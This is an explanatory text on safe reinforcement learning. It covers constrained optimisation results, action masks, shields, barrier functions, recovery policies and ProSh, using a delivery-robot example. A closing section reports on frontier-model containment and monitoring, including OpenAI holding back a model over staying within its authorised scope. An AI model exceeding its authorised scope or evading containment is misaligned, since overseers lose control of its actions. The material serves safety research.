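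SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. For finite environments, the paper proves that if a zero-cost policy exists, an idealised version of the algorithm approaches zero cost and the highest reward among zero-cost policies. The tested version uses estimated gradients, which the proof does not cover.

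| Task | SB-TRPO: reward | SB-TRPO: cost | SB-TRPO: episodes without a violation | CPO: reward | CPO: cost | CPO: episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Point Push | 0.43 | 8.0 | 79% | −1.6 | 5.8 | 77% |
| Car Push | 0.53 | 14 | 71% | −1.4 | 4.2 | 93% |
| Point Goal | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| Car Goal | 2.1 | 18 | 66% | −0.89 | 13 | 82% |
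| Hopper Velocity | 860 | under 0.001 | 100% | 880 | 0 | 100% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 49 | 0.87 | 98% | −3.8 | 0.016 | 99% |

SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety better than CPO, which earned negative reward on five of the seven tasks. But on the four push and goal tasks, between 21% and 34% of SB-TRPO's episodes included a violation, although the stated limit was zero. No algorithm completed more than 93% of its episodes without a violation on any of these four tasks. CUP earned a reward of 7.2 on Point Goal, three times as much as SB-TRPO, but only 15% of its episodes were free of violations.

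A cost limit of zero is a particular problem for Lagrangian methods. The cost can't fall below the limit, so the multiplier can only go up, and the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. Allowing the ten other methods a cost of 15 didn't help either. On the easier tasks, they became less safe without earning much more reward.

Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all of these methods. They recommend adding safeguards when the trained policy is deployed.

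### Taking an action away

The simplest safeguard is an action mask, a list of the actions that the agent may take in each state. The program sets the probability of every other action to zero and scales up the probabilities of the allowed actions so that they add up to 1. Suppose the delivery robot's policy gives the corridor a probability of 0.7, the detour 0.2 and a third, harmless route 0.1. Masking the corridor raises the detour's probability to 2/3 and the third route's to 1/3.

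In the original example there are only two routes, so a mask on the action "enter corridor" leaves the detour. The robot can reach X, the ending with an injury, only through the corridor. Therefore

P(injury) = P(enter corridor) × 0.1 = 0 × 0.1 = 0.

This calculation doesn't depend on the reward or on training. The result would be the same whether the corridor earned 10 points or ten million. Even an untrained robot that picks a route at random injures someone in 5% of deliveries without the mask and in none with it. With a penalty of 50 and an entropy bonus, the robot still took the corridor 27% of the time, whereas the mask makes that probability exactly zero at any temperature.

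The masked task is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, so standard algorithms can solve it. When actions are continuous, such as speeds or steering angles, a program can replace a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. If the designer permits speeds up to 0.2 and the policy outputs 0.9, the robot drives at 0.2.

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a learning method around this replacement. A rule supplied from outside, called a predicate, classifies each combination of state and action as permitted or forbidden. The learner can propose any action, and the "Guardian" executes the closest permitted one. The program also considers only permitted actions when it estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from a state. Otherwise, the estimates would include rewards that the agent can never collect, such as the corridor's 10 points.

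The paper proves that value estimates restricted in this way converge to a unique solution. The proof takes the predicate as given, so it would also hold for a predicate that permitted the corridor and banned the detour.

### Looking further than one step

A mask that forbids only immediately harmful actions can take effect too late. Once the delivery robot is in the corridor, it has no safe move left, so the restriction has to apply one step earlier, at S.

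*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) brought shields into reinforcement learning to enforce requirements written in temporal logic. The designer supplies the requirement and a simplified model of how the environment can behave, and a program uses them to compute the shield before learning begins. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions at each step or check the agent's choice and correct it if necessary. It is meant to interfere as little as possible, so it forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation.

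For a ban on certain states in a finite environment, the calculation works backwards from failure:

1. Start with every state except the banned ones.
2. Remove any state in which every available action might lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.
4. In each state that is left, permit only the actions that are certain to stay in the set.

For the delivery robot, step 1 removes X. Step 2 removes C, because the only way forward from the corridor might lead to X. S stays because the robot can take the detour from there, and step 4 permits only the detour at S. The remaining states are the viable ones if the designer requires every possible outcome to be safe.

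A shield of this kind never excludes a policy that is certain to obey the ban. Such a policy can't enter a state that the procedure removes, because from there it would risk a violation whatever it did. If the rule depends on earlier events, the agent's state should include whatever the shield stores about them. Otherwise the shield will sometimes allow and sometimes block the same action in what appears to be the same state.

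### Barrier functions and backup controllers

The backwards calculation needs a finite list of states. Engineers who work with continuous motion often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h that is zero or positive in the states where the machine may be and negative elsewhere. In a system that moves in steps, a filter permits an action only if

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Let h be a slow robot's distance from a wall in metres, and let α be 0.2. At 10 metres, the robot may move up to 2 metres closer in one step, and at 5 metres only 1. If the policy asks for 4 metres at a distance of 10, the filter cuts this to 2. Each step uses up at most a fifth of the remaining distance, so the robot never reaches the wall.

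Distance alone is a bad barrier function for anything with momentum. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. When it is 30 metres from a wall, the distance is still positive but a crash is certain. If h is instead the distance minus the stopping distance, it is −10 at that point, and the filter would have made the car slow down much earlier. The filter guarantees that h never falls below zero if it starts at or above zero and some available action always satisfies the condition. To establish that such an action always exists, the designer needs a good h and an accurate model of the machine.

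Recovery policies avoid the need to find such a function for the whole task. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region where that controller is known to keep the machine safe indefinitely. The learned policy may leave the region as long as the backup controller could still bring the machine back. RECREG hands over control on a similar principle, but it learns its safety policy.

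*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this without requiring the machine's dynamics to be known in advance. The program learns them with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of error to each prediction. Before every step, it predicts what would happen if the learned policy acted once and the backup controller then took over for a fixed number of steps. For each of those steps, it computes an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that should contain the machine's true state with a chosen probability. If every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the backup controller's region, the learned action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

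The guarantee adds up the risk over the steps, so if the tolerated risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, the machine stays safe for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 0.9. This assumes that the machine starts in the backup controller's region, that the controller keeps it there, and that its dynamics are smooth. It also assumes that the Gaussian processes' margins of error are accurate and that their bell-shaped predictions are close enough to the truth. The learned policy can be any neural network, since none of these assumptions concerns it.

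Goodall tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, with five runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations on any task. On one obstacle course, an ordinary Lagrangian method earned 34.2 points, compared with 22.9 for the shielded agent, but the Lagrangian method broke the safety rule in every episode.

### A shield that allows some harm

All of these methods either allow or forbid each action. That works for a ban, but it can't make the delivery robot use the corridor in 40% of deliveries. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example of the same problem, in which the best policy within budget chooses a costly action and a free one equally often. A classic shield can't produce this policy because it blocks the costly action altogether. Sauté RL can't find it either, because any run that uses the costly action goes over budget.

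Their method, ProSh, restricts the probabilities of actions. As in Sauté RL, the state includes a remaining budget, but here the budget is for expected cost. A "cost critic", a network trained alongside the policy, estimates the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action. The policy proposes a probability for each action and allots the action part of the budget. The shield raises any allotment below the critic's estimate. If the average allotment then fits the budget, the shield leaves the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, it shifts just enough probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost to bring the average down to the budget.

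Suppose the delivery robot proposes to take the corridor every time and the critic correctly estimates its cost at 0.1. With a budget of 0.04, the shield sends the robot to the detour with probability

(0.1 − 0.04) / (0.1 − 0) = 0.6.

The robot therefore enters the corridor in 40% of deliveries, exactly as under the best feasible policy, although its own policy proposed something different. If the critic estimated the corridor's cost at 0.05, the same calculation would give 0.2. The robot would then enter the corridor in 80% of deliveries and cause 0.08 injuries per delivery, twice the budget.

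The paper's safety theorem makes this dependence explicit. If the starting budget d is large enough for the action that looks safest, the expected cost is at most

d + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.01, the second term is 2. That is tolerable beside the budget of 10 in most of the paper's experiments, but it would make a budget of 0.04 meaningless. The bound holds from the first training step, when the critic has learned nothing and its error may be very large. The proof that shielded policies can reach the best possible reward covers only deterministic environments.

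Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other algorithms on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, in three runs each. ProSh stayed within its cost budget throughout training on the two speed-limit tasks, and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. On the two goal tasks, its average cost stayed below the limit, but not by enough to count as fully safe under the paper's criterion. Only an algorithm based on Sauté RL met that criterion on the goal tasks, and it earned almost no reward.

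### Where a restriction can fail

The restriction covers only the dangers that the designer knew about and put into the predicate or the model. A mask on the corridor, for example, does not protect against a forklift that crosses the detour. Imperfect knowledge also led to violations in the experiments. Goodall's agents had violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes were accurate. In a test of Guardian on the Atari game *Seaquest*, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps. This was more than double that of the best alternative, but an active guard with a perfect predicate would have prevented violations entirely.

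Supporters of restrictions reply that engineers have less to check. A rule or a simple backup controller is far easier to examine than a neural network with millions of parameters, and engineers don't have to recheck the rule or controller each time the network changes. I find this argument convincing for a robot arm or a chemical plant, where the dangerous conditions are few and measurable, but much less convincing where nobody can list them.

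A restriction can also come too late, because once a gust of wind, a sensor fault or a gap in the model has taken the machine out of the viable states, every available action eventually leads to failure. Guardian's search for the nearest permitted action may then find none. Shields and recovery policies look ahead to prevent the agent's own choices from causing this, but that works only for disturbances the model includes. A designer therefore needs a rule for when no action is safe. ProSh, for example, takes the action with the lowest estimated cost when the remaining budget is too small for any action.

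Some restrictions exclude good policies. The mask on the corridor earns 1.6 points less per delivery than the best policy under a budget of 0.04. The backwards calculation would remove the corridor even if the risk of injury were one in a billion, because it considers only whether an outcome is possible. Caution about the model adds to the loss. In one of Goodall's tasks, where a cart had to move at a target speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent earned 30.7 points, while CPO earned 152 and kept the pole up in 98% of episodes. In another test, a hopping robot never fell and collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot.

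Goodall attributes the hopping result to the backup controller, whose verified region was too small, so a better controller might give the learned policy more room. Restrictions don't always reduce reward. Cai and colleagues tested their full method on 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of practice in each. On a scale where a human player scores 1, it averaged 3.02, against 2.69 for the next best method. When they removed the Guardian, scores fell in all six games they checked, and the *Amidar* score dropped from 286 to 172. The agent may learn the rest of the game faster because the Guardian keeps it from wasting practice on ruinous actions.

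### When the shield comes off

A policy that has only acted behind a shield may be dangerous without it. Suppose a shield replaces every command to enter the corridor with a command to enter the detour, but the training program records the robot's original command. Both commands then earn 6 points, so the robot does not learn to prefer either one. If an engineer later removes the shield and the robot breaks ties at random, it will enter the corridor in about half of its deliveries.

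Guardian stores the action that the agent carried out, which keeps the records accurate. But the robot then gets no experience of the corridor, so its estimate for that route never changes. Goodall's results show this problem. The shielded systems had no violations, but at the end of training the learned policies were still unsafe when they ran without the shield.

One answer is to keep the shield permanently and test it together with the policy. If the shield might fail, a designer can also make the policy less dependent on it by penalizing interventions. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point whenever the shield intervenes. A command to enter the corridor now earns 5 points and a command to enter the detour earns 6, so the robot learns to choose the detour. If the shield breaks, the robot will keep choosing the detour provided that it has stopped learning. If it continues to learn without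 the shield, the penalty no longer applies, and it will learn that the corridor earns 10 points.

Interventions are useful as a cost signal because they are much more frequent than injuries and hurt nobody. A designer can set a budget for them, such as one per hundred deliveries, and use a multiplier to find the weight on interventions. If the robot exceeds the budget, it becomes less efficient, but the shield still prevents injuries. Goodall uses a related method in the simulated runs that train the policy. When a run becomes unsafe, the program ends it and cancels all later rewards, so the policy has less to gain from actions that the shield would block.

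The masked task is an MDP, so the policy-invariance theorem applies to it. A potential can therefore speed up learning without changing which permitted policy is best. The mask can also prevent a side effect of shaping. If it forbade stepping into lava, the agent could never collect the immediate shaping reward that made lava attractive in the earlier experiments. The designer would need to know where the lava was, but would not need to choose a potential that made lava unattractive.

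### Restrictions on frontier models

Companies that train the most capable language models with reinforcement learning also combine restrictions with other safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Alignment means training a model to act as people intend, and containment limits what the model can reach, whatever it has learned. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those required in aviation and nuclear power. On the same day, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. According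 to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. It recommended training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before each new stage, but it warned against relying on sandboxing alone. OpenAI depends more on containment and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is least certain. Once in use, a model needs many of the abilities that containment removes, so safety then depends more on how the model uses them.
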